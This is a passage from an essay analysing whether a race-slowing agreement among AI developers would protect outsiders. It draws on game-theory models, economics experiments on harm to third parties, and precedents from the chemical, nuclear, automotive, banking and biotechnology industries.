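Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable and the stakes of reaching transformative AI first are high. A large enough lead prevents a race when ordinary advances are worth little, because the laggard either accepts a deal or gives up, but no lead is large enough when they are worth too much.

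Sharing technology can persuade a lagging developer to stop racing in cases where paying it would not. A laggard that receives a single large payment can take it and keep racing. If the leader pays regularly instead, a laggard that does no research falls further behind until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this, so it prefers to start racing before the payments end. The leader expects that and stops paying sooner, and the same reasoning applied to each earlier payment can make the deal collapse at the outset. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

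The deal can work even without good monitoring. If transformative AI is far off or accidents are very harmful, a laggard may gain nothing from researching in secret, because it would receive the leader's technology anyway and would have to pay for the research and risk causing an accident.

Stafford and Trager compare their proposal to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. They acknowledge that evidence on such exchanges is mixed. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons, although one of these studies also finds that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

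This deal would give non-parties only part of what they need. In the model, there are half as many accidents per period because one side is researching instead of two, but the leader continues at full speed until it reaches transformative AI. Pacing would also require a promise from the leader.

### Who could undo an American agreement?

Any American developer that stayed out could weaken an agreement, but Chinese developers are the hardest to include. Some of them release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. If American companies held back new products, customers could turn to those models. Even if the Chinese developers joined an agreement later, they could not recall copies already downloaded.

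Chinese open-weight models appear to be only slightly behind the best American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported in July that one of them, Kimi K3, had rattled Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of the best American models. *America First*, an essay on Substack, puts the lag of such models at "only months". Anthropic says that distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. According to The Decoder, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026 of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

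These figures are judgments about a gap that keeps changing, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying its models. "A few months" is also Anthropic's estimate of how closely Chinese companies can follow by using distillation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic expects an American lead of 12 to 24 months if the government tightens controls on chips, cloud computing and distillation, and near-parity if it does not.

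If non-signatories keep their usual pace, American developers can pause for about the length of their lead before someone catches up. They would probably resume sooner to keep some of that lead. In an older interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that with a two-year lead, American companies might spend six months making their systems safe. The same proportion of a four-month lead is one month.

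A short pause may not reduce the danger much. In Gan's scenario, if all three developers halve their research, they finish about four months later and the risk falls only from 75% to 66%, even without counting any danger from developers abroad.

A pause could last longer if non-signatories depend on copying the signatories. *America First* argues that slowing American companies would probably also slow open models elsewhere, based partly on researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what drives those models' progress. Followers might still close the gap as fast as before, because they could copy what American companies had already released. But once they caught up, they would have nobody to copy and might advance more slowly.

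American developers could pause for longer if they had a larger lead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that the United States extend its lead over China to gain time for managing the risks. Anthropic favours restricting chips, since it thinks China can't build more powerful models than America's without American chips. Extending the lead this way conflicts with Stafford and Trager's approach, in which the leader shares technology with the laggard. In the Goldilocks range, the leader shares only because the laggard is close enough to be a threat. Restrictions might therefore allow a longer pause but make it harder to reach a deal that includes China.

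### Does one reckless developer cancel the benefit?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence, argues that a single incautious project outside the agreement could undo the caution of every country in it. An agreement that only careful developers join could even increase the danger, because it would slow them down while reckless developers move ahead.

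The same team nonetheless writes that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker" if the members control the supply of advanced chips. Production depends on a few companies, since Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines needed for the most advanced ones. Members could deny chips to countries that stayed out, and those countries' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

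That remedy relies mainly on governments. Companies can't impose export controls or sanctions, so an agreement among developers would be more vulnerable to non-signatories than the treaty the team proposes. Even export controls could become less effective over time, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to build a dangerous system.

Gan's model supports the more hopeful view that restraint by only some developers still lowers risk. If the developers outside the agreement kept racing at 50%, his formulas imply a risk of 61% with one of three developers restrained, 39% with two and 6% with all three. Each additional signatory lowers the risk, and the last one lowers it most. A lone non-signatory might also slow down somewhat, since it would have no close rival to beat.

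But all three developers in Gan's model are equally careful at any given speed, so the model leaves out the main worry about non-signatories, which is that they may be more reckless. Suppose instead that the risk depends only on which developer builds superintelligence first. A careful group has an 80% chance of being first, and its system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A reckless rival has a 20% chance of being first, and its system would have a 50% chance of causing one. The overall risk is 26%.

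| What the careful group does | Chance that the reckless rival is first | Risk from the careful group's system | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't pause | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| Pauses briefly | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Pauses for a long time | 60% | 5% | 32% |

With these invented figures, the brief pause helps because the group uses the time to halve its own risk and usually stays ahead. The long pause makes its system even safer, but the rival is then more likely to finish first. Non-parties would want the group to end its pause once another month would add more danger from the rival than it would remove from the group's own system. Finding that point requires knowing how far behind the rival is and how much safer each month makes the group's system, and current estimates of both are rough.

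## Do people protect outsiders when they cooperate among themselves?

Even if every developer signed and kept an agreement, non-parties would get only as much protection as the developers chose to give. In the two-developer example, the developers would choose the safest option only if each gave non-parties' losses at least 2.2% of the weight it gave its own. Economists have run experiments in which a few people make choices that affect others who have no say. The results give some idea of how much weight people put on outsiders when real money is involved.

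### When the best outcome for insiders hurts someone else

One of these experiments, from *Communication and Coordination in Games with Third-Party Externalities* (Bradley, 2015), has a gap much like the one between the developers' joint optimum and the social optimum. X and Y each pick "low" or "high" without talking to each other, while Z makes no decision. The payoffs below are the earnings of X, Y and Z, in that order.

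| | Y picks low | Y picks high |
|---|---|---|
| X picks low | 5, 5, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| X picks high | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 7, −6 |

If X and Y pick differently, everyone gets nothing, so both picking low and both picking high are equilibria. X and Y earn the most when both pick high, but the three players together then earn 8, compared with 14 when both pick low.

James Bland and Nikos Nikiforakis designed the game and varied what Z received when both players picked high. *Tacit Coordination in Games with Third-Party Externalities* (2013) reported that the effect on Z had only a limited influence on players' choices, and that a large majority would take an action that raised their own income slightly at Z's expense. The published version, *Coordination with third-party externalities* (2015), is a little more positive. It found that players were more willing to give up money to spare Z a large loss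 than a small one, but many appeared to ignore Z even when the loss was large.

Some of the people who ignored Z did care about outsiders. Bland and Nikiforakis also had their subjects choose how to divide money in a separate task, with no partner to coordinate with. Many who took others into account in that task behaved as if they were selfish in the game.

A player's expectations about its partner can explain this. Suppose X gives Z's earnings half the weight of its own. X then values the low outcome at 7 and the high outcome at 4, so it prefers that both players pick low. But if X thinks Y is more than 64% likely to pick high, X does better by picking high too, because a mismatch is worth nothing. Two players who both prefer to protect Z can still harm Z because each expects the other to be selfish.

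If wrong expectations are the problem, talking should help. Bradley tested this in an undergraduate thesis with 90 students at NYU Abu Dhabi, 30 in each role. Before the game, the 60 students in the roles of X and Y chose privately between payoffs to X, Y and Z of (5, 5, 4) and (7, 7, −6), and 29 of them (48%) chose the first. These 29 each gave up 2 so that Z would be 10 better off, which implies that they valued Z's earnings at least 20% as much as their own, well above the 2.2% that developers would need.

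In some sessions, X and Y then each wrote a message of up to 140 characters about what they intended to do, and the software delivered one of the two at random. The messages had no significant effect on how often players picked low. Bradley cautions that the sample was small and that the type of message may have mattered. AI developers can negotiate for months, so they can probably correct wrong expectations more easily than students limited to one short message. But negotiation won't help non-parties if it reveals that most of the developers prefer the less cautious option.

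### Does it matter how close the outsiders are?

In the coordination game, a player who is the only one to protect Z ends up with nothing. Delaney and Jacobson (2013), in *Those Outsiders*, avoided this problem by letting each person decide separately how much harm to do. Their 236 subjects at Georgia State University played in groups of four for eight rounds. In each round, every member received 20 tokens and could keep them or put them in a common fund. Members earned 2 cents for each token they kept. Each token in the fund paid 1 cent to each of the four members but took 3 cents from each of two outsiders.

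Each contributed token therefore gained the group 2 cents and cost the outsiders 6. A selfish member would contribute nothing, and so would a member who cared equally about everyone. Members had a reason to contribute mainly if they cared more about their own group than about outsiders, or if they wanted to return other members' generosity.

The outsiders were either "local" or "remote". Local outsiders were members of other groups in the same session, and participants learned only at the end whether they had been one. Remote outsiders sat in a different room and filled in a short survey for a fixed payment, which the group's contributions then reduced.

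| Who was harmed | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 47% |
| Local outsiders | 25% |
| Remote outsiders | 43% |

Contributions fell by almost half when the outsiders were local, but when they were remote the fall was small and not statistically significant. At the average contribution in the remote version, each member gained about $1.39 from the group's cooperation over the eight rounds, while each outsider lost about $8.33.

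A group's contributions never hurt its own members, so subjects didn't spare local outsiders out of fear for their own earnings. They may have found it easier to imagine being in the local outsiders' position because they might be in it themselves. But the difference in treatment between local and remote outsiders is less certain than it looks from the averages. Each subject played once with outsiders and once without, and when Delaney and Jacobson analyzed only the game each subject played first, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

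Non-parties to an AI agreement can resemble either kind of outsider, depending on the risk. A catastrophe that could kill anyone would also endanger the developers' own staff and families, as in the local version. A cyberattack on hospitals in a country where a developer has no office, or harm to later generations, is closer to the remote version.

Delaney and Jacobson also tested whether members would do each other favours at the outsiders' expense. In some sessions, members took turns as the favoured member, who earned 3 cents instead of 1 from each token in the fund. The favoured member contributed nearly everything, as a self-interested person would. The others gave more when the favoured member had been generous to them earlier, whether or not their contributions harmed outsiders. Adding outsiders had no statistically significant effect on how much these other members gave.

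The instructions never suggested this exchange of favours, which makes it more plausible that firms would take turns pushing ahead of safety, as they can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Outsiders can't join such an exchange because they have no favours to offer.

Communication among insiders can leave outsiders worse off. Delaney and Jacobson describe earlier experiments by Schwartz-Shea and Simmons, in which two players could cooperate only by reducing a donation to charity. Players cooperated more when they could talk to each other, and also when they thought the charity was less deserving.

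### Concern for outsiders, or fear of falling behind them?

People may hold back from harming outsiders for reasons that have little to do with concern for them. *We Are Not Alone* (Engel and Rockenbach, 2009) reports an experiment in which groups contributed to a shared project that also affected bystanders. Members contributed less if they risked ending up with less money than the bystanders, whether the project harmed the bystanders or helped them. According to Delaney and Jacobson's summary, this reduction disappeared when members started with so much money that they could not fall behind.

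Another abstract of *We are not alone* describes the results differently, reporting that effects on bystanders made almost no difference unless the group had first formed an explicit norm about how much to contribute. Neither account gives much reason to expect that harm to bystanders alone will make people hold back.

AI developers are much richer than most of the people they might harm, so fear of falling behind would do little to make them protect the public. That fear could also weaken an agreement, because a developer that pays for precautions may resent a non-signatory that benefits from them without paying, and may cut its own precautions in response.

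### Letting everyone vote before they know their role

Outsiders did better in a later experiment that gave them a vote. In *Give Everybody a Voice!*, Engel and Rockenbach (2014) studied 36 groups at the University of Erfurt, each with four active members and three bystanders. Every member started each round with 20 tokens, and active members could contribute 0, 10 or 20 of them. For each token contributed, every active member received 0.4. Every bystander lost 0.2, gained 0.2 or was unaffected, depending on the version of the game.

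In the harmful version, if all four active members contributed everything, each earned 32 and each bystander was left with 4. If nobody contributed, each of the seven kept 20. The total was 140 either way, so contributing only moved money from the bystanders to the active members.

The bystanders had no vote during the first ten rounds. Active members contributed about as much when contributing hurt the bystanders as when it didn't, and the differences between the versions were not statistically significant.

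All seven then voted on how much the active members should contribute over ten more rounds. They voted before a new random draw decided who would be active, and the result was only a recommendation.

| Effect of contributions on bystanders | Groups that recommended contributing all 20 | Change in average contribution after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1 of 9 | −2.7 tokens |
| None | 6 of 9 | +3.1 tokens |
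| Benefit | 6 of 9 | +0.5 tokens (not significant) |

In the harmful version, active members cut their contributions after the vote, even though nobody could force them to and doing so lowered their own earnings. Another nine groups played the version with no effect on bystanders and, after ten rounds, started again without voting. Their contributions barely changed, so restarting alone probably doesn't explain the effect of the vote.

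The voters did not yet know whether they would be active or bystanders, and this may have mattered as much as the vote itself. In the harmful version, the expected payoff was 20 whatever the group chose, so someone who cared only about average earnings had no reason to prefer one option over another. But a high contribution could leave a voter with only 4, so people who disliked risk or inequality had reason to vote for a low one. People who had been bystanders in the first ten rounds were also much more likely to vote for zero than people who had been active.

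AI developers and most of the public already know which group they belong to. The experiment doesn't show whether developers would follow a recommendation from people whose interests openly differ from theirs.

The vote also failed to help outsiders when helping them required generosity. In the version where contributions benefited bystanders, most groups recommended giving everything, but active members often gave less. If three members gave all 20 tokens and the fourth gave nothing, the three earned 24 each, the fourth earned 44 and each bystander earned 32. Engel and Rockenbach find that active members gave less after rounds in which they had earned less than the bystanders. They hypothesize that joint decisions most need enforcement when they leave the people who must act worse off relative to others. They draw no immediate policy conclusions from an experiment with such small groups.

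### Protecting people who come later

Later generations can't vote in today's elections, and Gardiner argues that each generation has a selfish reason to pass burdens on to the next. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand, Peysakhovich and Nowak (2014) tested whether people would still leave something for their successors. Groups of five shared a pool of 100 units, from which each member could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group only if the members took no more than 50 in total; otherwise, later groups got nothing. Members gained nothing by taking less.

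When each member chose freely, groups almost always destroyed the resource. Most people did not take too much, but a greedy minority was enough to ruin it. For example, if four members each take the sustainable share of 10 and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the next group gets nothing.

The resource consistently survived when each of the five members voted on an amount and everyone had to take the median, or middle, vote. If three members vote for 10 and two vote for 20, the median is 10, so each takes 10 and the group takes 50. The vote restrained the greedy minority and reassured members who would hold back only if others did.

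This is the most encouraging of these results for non-parties, because the voters protected future groups that had no vote. A binding agreement among developers could work the same way if most of them cared about later generations and a few did not. But median voting protects future groups only if at least half of the voters want to protect them. If three of the five vote for 20, the two careful members must also take 20 under the rule.

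Voting also did not reliably protect the resource when it bound only some members. If a vote limits three members to 10 each, the other two can still take 20 each, for a total of 70. A developer that refuses to sign could similarly undo an agreement's benefits for later generations.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Unlike the people in the voting experiment, who knew exactly how much they could safely take, developers don't know how far AI capability can advance before it becomes catastrophic. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much knowing such a limit matters. Groups of ten had to contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe that would cost every member money. They first discussed a target through nonbinding proposals and pledges, then decided how much to give.

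When players knew that the group needed 150 units, most groups reached the target. Uncertainty about how much money a catastrophe would cost them made little difference. But when players knew only that the target was between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed. They still pledged substantial amounts but contributed much less than they had promised.

Uncertainty about the threshold weakens each player's incentive to contribute. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of the ten players 15 and each unit of precaution costs 1. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has reached 149, the last unit saves the player who buys it 15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more unit within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth 0.15 to the buyer and 1.5 to the whole group. A selfish player won't buy the unit,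 even though it is worth more to the group than it costs.

This experiment suggests that pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model may depend heavily on the firms knowing where the safety threshold is. An agreed limit on computing power would give developers an equally clear threshold only if crossing it had a definite consequence, such as rivals going back to full speed.

The players in this experiment failed to prevent the catastrophe even though it hurt them, which gave them a selfish reason to prevent it. They would probably do no better if much of the damage fell on people outside the group.

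### From students to companies

AI companies differ from the people in these experiments in ways that could make them either more or less careful with outsiders.

The amounts at stake were tiny. In the harmful version of Engel and Rockenbach's voting experiment, full cooperation earned each active member an extra 18 euro cents a round and took 24 cents from each bystander. People may find it easy to be generous with such sums. A developer that delays a model might give up billions. Most of that money belongs to shareholders, who can put pressure on a chief executive for giving up too much of it. But the harm from AI could also be vastly greater, and Bland and Nikiforakis found that people make more effort to prevent large losses than small ones.

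Harm to outsiders was also certain in most of these experiments. Students who picked "high" together knew that Z would lose 6. By contrast, a developer that rejects a further precaution may be exposing the public to a 2% chance of disaster, and its managers can tell themselves that nothing will happen. They may also believe that their own systems are safer than their rivals', a justification that participants in the experiments didn't have.

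Anonymity probably made the students in Delaney and Jacobson's experiment less careful. They didn't know who else was in their group, and even the experimenters couldn't tell who had made which decision. Journalists, employees and regulators watch AI companies, so a company that visibly endangers the public may lose customers and staff. But this pressure is weaker for what happens inside a company before a release, and a company can also benefit from merely looking careful.

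A company's decisions also pass through managers, a board and investors. Each may feel less responsible for the result than a student who decides alone, although a board could stop a reckless chief executive.

These experiments mostly left out competitive pressure. Delaney and Jacobson gave every subject 20 new tokens each round, however generous that person had been before. But a developer that gives up profit to protect outsiders has less money for its next model than a less scrupulous rival. Even if most developers began with as much concern for outsiders as Bradley's students showed, the least concerned could gradually gain a larger share of the industry.

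## What did such agreements do for outsiders in other industries?

Companies competing for customers have made agreements that affect outsiders' safety for decades. Researchers have studied the chemical industry's agreement most closely, because American law requires chemical plants to report their pollution.

### Responsible Care

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The people who lived near the plants were not parties to it, but members promised to follow more than 100 management practices covering pollution, plant safety and emergency plans.

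The programme required effort but not results. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded their own progress, and the association expelled none of them for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies. They used emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant would normally emit given its size and branch of the industry. Plants that emitted more got worse scores.

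Companies that joined the programme were dirtier than comparable companies to begin with, and they improved more slowly than non-members after joining. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. They found no statistically significant effect, but few companies joined or left, so this test could easily have missed one. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement even if it had done no better than non-members.

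King and Lenox suggest that the trouble arose because the members shared a reputation. Fishermen who overfish lose their own catch, but a chemical company that pollutes a river loses only if people think worse of the industry. A trade association can protect that reputation by changing what people think, without making the river any cleaner. Each member is also tempted to leave the work to others because, as Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails.

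Companies choose whether to join, so comparing members with non-members can mislead. If companies whose pollution is hardest to cut join to get help, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. In an example from an earlier version of their paper, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme without directly changing how much that plant pollutes. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so this increase offset more than three years of average cuts.

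Membership seems to have had the opposite effect on accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimate that membership prevented about three such accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a fall of 69%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on pollution. The result is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, the effect on fatal accidents is not significant, and a different method lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants.

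If both results are right, a simple explanation is that members took the precautions that benefited them. An accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, so preventing one saves it money. Many toxic releases, however, were legal, and cutting them meant buying new equipment for the neighbours' benefit. The two developers in the earlier example also acted in their own interest when they agreed to restrain themselves but would not stop for safety tests.

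The association later tried to make the programme stricter. In 2002 it announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member, and in 2005 it launched the scheme, giving members until the end of 2007 to complete their audits (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

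The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, but certification did not require any particular level of emissions. Similarly, if an AI agreement only requires a developer to have a risk process, even an honest and well-informed evaluator inside the company can only confirm that the process exists.

### Hostages of each other

American nuclear operators made a much stronger agreement after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, within the year, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since. It had 27 members in 2007. The people living around the reactors, who would suffer most from a large release of radiation, were not members.

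Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other* because operators believed that another serious accident at any one plant could end nuclear power for all of them. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes a similar view from the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on its worst performers.

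The operators also had a financial stake in each other's safety. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, all of them must contribute to compensation if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear policy, argues that Three Mile Island made them realise they were in effect insuring each other. The law had shifted part of the public's loss to every operator, up to a limit.

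INPO inspects each plant with teams that include engineers on loan from other operators. When the oil spill commission reported in 2011, these teams were visiting 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The team gives the plant a numerical grade and follows up on the problems it finds. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that if an operator doesn't respond, INPO's head goes to its chief executive, then if necessary to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. INPO had never suspended an operator by then, but a suspended operator would struggle to get insurance. The operators' mutual insurer can read INPO's evaluations.

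The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs INPO's oversight with its power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC an assessment it had made of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They borrow Rees's description of the regulator as a "gorilla in the closet". Responsible Care had no comparable regulator behind it.

The threat of action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may have been fairly weak. According to *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the government watchdog group POGO, the NRC had dismissed more than half of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring operators to do anything. Some of those issues may have deserved dismissal. But the threat of regulation disciplines an industry only if companies expect the regulator to act.

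INPO's own figures show a large improvement. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no such shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had both fallen by a factor of seven. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was also tightening its rules after Three Mile Island.

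These figures measure what happened to operators and their workers, so they are only indirect evidence about the public's risk, which comes mainly from very rare accidents. No American reactor has melted down since 1979, but that could be true even if the danger never fell. POGO quotes an NRC commissioner who said in 1985 that the NRC put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50%. If that estimate was right and the danger stayed the same, the chance of forty years without a severe accident was still about one in four. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and NRC inspections had missed the damage.

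The public also cannot see INPO's grades, because members must keep them confidential. This probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, but people who live beside a badly run plant may not know about its problems.

INPO has lasted, and it and the NRC jointly prepared the agency's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), on nuclear safety. But INPO never asked its members to do less of what earned them money. Safer plants broke down less often and sold more electricity. Most utilities in 1979 also had a local monopoly, so an operator that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less, whereas an AI developer that slows down can expect to lose some.

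### Agreeing not to do better

Both of those agreements at least aimed to protect outsiders. Rivals can also agree to protect them less.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers (General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors) and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 to hold back equipment that would reduce smog. According to the complaint, they had agreed to share their pollution-control patents without charge and to introduce new equipment only on agreed dates. Under such an agreement, no company could gain by inventing better equipment or installing it first.

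The people breathing the air, especially in Los Angeles, had no part in the agreement. In 1964 the carmakers told California that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 model year. The state then approved four devices from outside manufacturers, which under state law made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then found that they could fit their own controls to those models.

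The companies settled the case before trial in 1969 through a consent decree, which is a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. They promised not to restrain competition in pollution controls and to license existing patents free of charge, but they admitted nothing and paid no fine. No court ruled on the accusations, and nobody established how much smog the alleged delays caused.

A small example shows why carmakers might want such an agreement. Suppose two carmakers, A and B, each earn 50. A cleaner exhaust costs 5 to fit, and a company that fits one alone takes customers worth 8 from its rival. The table lists A's profit first.

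| | B fits it | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A fits it | 45, 45 | 53, 42 |
| A doesn't | 42, 53 | 50, 50 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both carmakers fit the device and earn 45 each, although each would earn 50 if they agreed not to fit it. Unlike in the AI developers' dilemma, the public is better off here when the players fail to cooperate. The agreement would gain the carmakers 10 in total, while drivers' neighbours would lose, say, 100 from the extra smog.

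In the smog case, the carmakers may have worried more about regulators than about customers, because if one company showed that a device worked, the government could require all of them to use it.

German carmakers made a similar agreement about diesel engines. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had colluded between 2009 and 2014 over a system that removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust by spraying in a urea solution called AdBlue. The companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. They had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and each knew that the others would not compete by using it fully.

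The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The agreement was illegal regardless of its effects, so the Commission did not have to calculate how much extra pollution people had breathed. It did not object to some of the companies' other cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tanks.

An AI agreement could do the same kind of harm in the name of safety. Suppose developers agree on a common set of tests to run before release. If the tests are a minimum, a careful developer can still run more and advertise that it did. If the developers also agree that nobody will run more, or that nobody will publish worrying results without the others' consent, they remove a reason to be more careful than the rest. Outsiders therefore need to know whether the parties have agreed to restrict something dangerous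 or something protective.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

In April 2021, 43 banks founded the UN-sponsored Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Each promised to cut the emissions financed by its lending and investment to net zero by 2050, and to set its own interim targets. The people climate change will hurt most, many of them not yet born, took no part. The alliance grew to more than 140 banks.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance grew partly because members had to do little at first. A bank that missed its targets faced no penalty beyond embarrassment and, at worst, removal from the list. *Business as usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used European loan records to compare banks that had made net-zero commitments with banks that hadn't. The committed banks did not cut lending to the industries they had promised to clean up any more than the other banks did, and they did not increase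 their financing of renewable energy. Their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets.

Belonging to the alliance then became a liability. In October 2022, nineteen US state attorneys general demanded documents from six large American banks about their membership. Republicans in Congress investigated whether such climate alliances were illegal cartels. No court ruled that the alliance had broken the law, but the prospect of lawsuits and lost state business was enough to make banks leave. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump's re-election, and the other five had followed by early January. Canadian and Japanese banks left over the next few months, and HSBC, Barclays and UBS left in the summer. The remaining members loosened the rules in April 2025 and voted to close the alliance in October.

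Like Responsible Care, this agreement was held together by reputation, so it depended on whose opinion mattered most to the banks. Membership pleased investors and governments in 2021, but by 2025 it angered a government that could hurt the banks more. A bank's own losses from climate change were too small and too distant to keep it in the agreement.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

The closest precedent for a pause in AI development comes from biology. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining DNA from different organisms. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria.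 Such bacteria might infect laboratory workers and then spread to the public.

Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere observed the pause, although many disliked it. They had several reasons to comply. The pause covered only a few experiments, and they expected it to end soon. They and their staff would have been the first to fall ill. Most worked in universities and depended on grants that public funders could stop. A secret experiment was also of little use to them, because scientists gain credit by publishing, and publishing would have exposed the breach. An AI developer, by contrast, can use a secret model to build a better one.

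The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with a few lawyers and a group of journalists. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they estimated to be more dangerous, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into rules for everyone it funded.

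The public had almost no say in recombinant DNA research until the summer of 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them. Early in 1977, after adding some safeguards, the city let the work go ahead. Residents got a say because a local government could stop research within its borders.

Nobody can say how much harm the pause prevented, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than scientists had feared. It probably delayed little of value. Companies had hardly entered the field, and Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists could speak freely then because most of them worked for public institutions. The first big biotechnology company, Genentech, opened in 1976. A seven-month pause would have been harder to agree on with investors waiting for results.

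### What do AI developers have in common with these cases?

Four features help explain which agreements lasted: whether all the parties would suffer if things went wrong, whether they could detect a breach, whether anyone outside could enforce the agreement, and how many parties it had.

| | Shared downside | Could the parties see a breach? | Outside enforcement | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Mainly reputation | Rarely, since companies graded themselves | None | 130 to 160 chemical producers in the 1990s |
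| INPO | Reputation and shared liability | Yes, through inspections | Regulator and insurer | 27 in 2007 |
| US carmakers | Stricter rules for all | Yes, on cars for sale | None in its favour | 4 |
| German carmakers | Higher costs for all | Yes, from tank sizes | None in its favour | 3 groups |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Weak | Partly, from published targets | None | 43, later over 140 |
| DNA pause | Infection and stricter laws | Mostly, on publication | Funders | A small field |
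| AI developers | Partial | Releases yes, training much less | Little | About 6 |

AI developers are clearly few in number, but the car cases show why this should not reassure outsiders much. Those agreements were easier to keep because they had few parties and breaches were easy to spot, and they did harm for as long as the parties kept them.

The shared downside matters more to non-parties because it determines what members want to prevent. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, which gives developers a reason to police each other to prevent spectacular accidents. Under Responsible Care, chemical companies did less about routine pollution, which suggests that AI developers would do less about harm that is gradual, legal or hard to trace.

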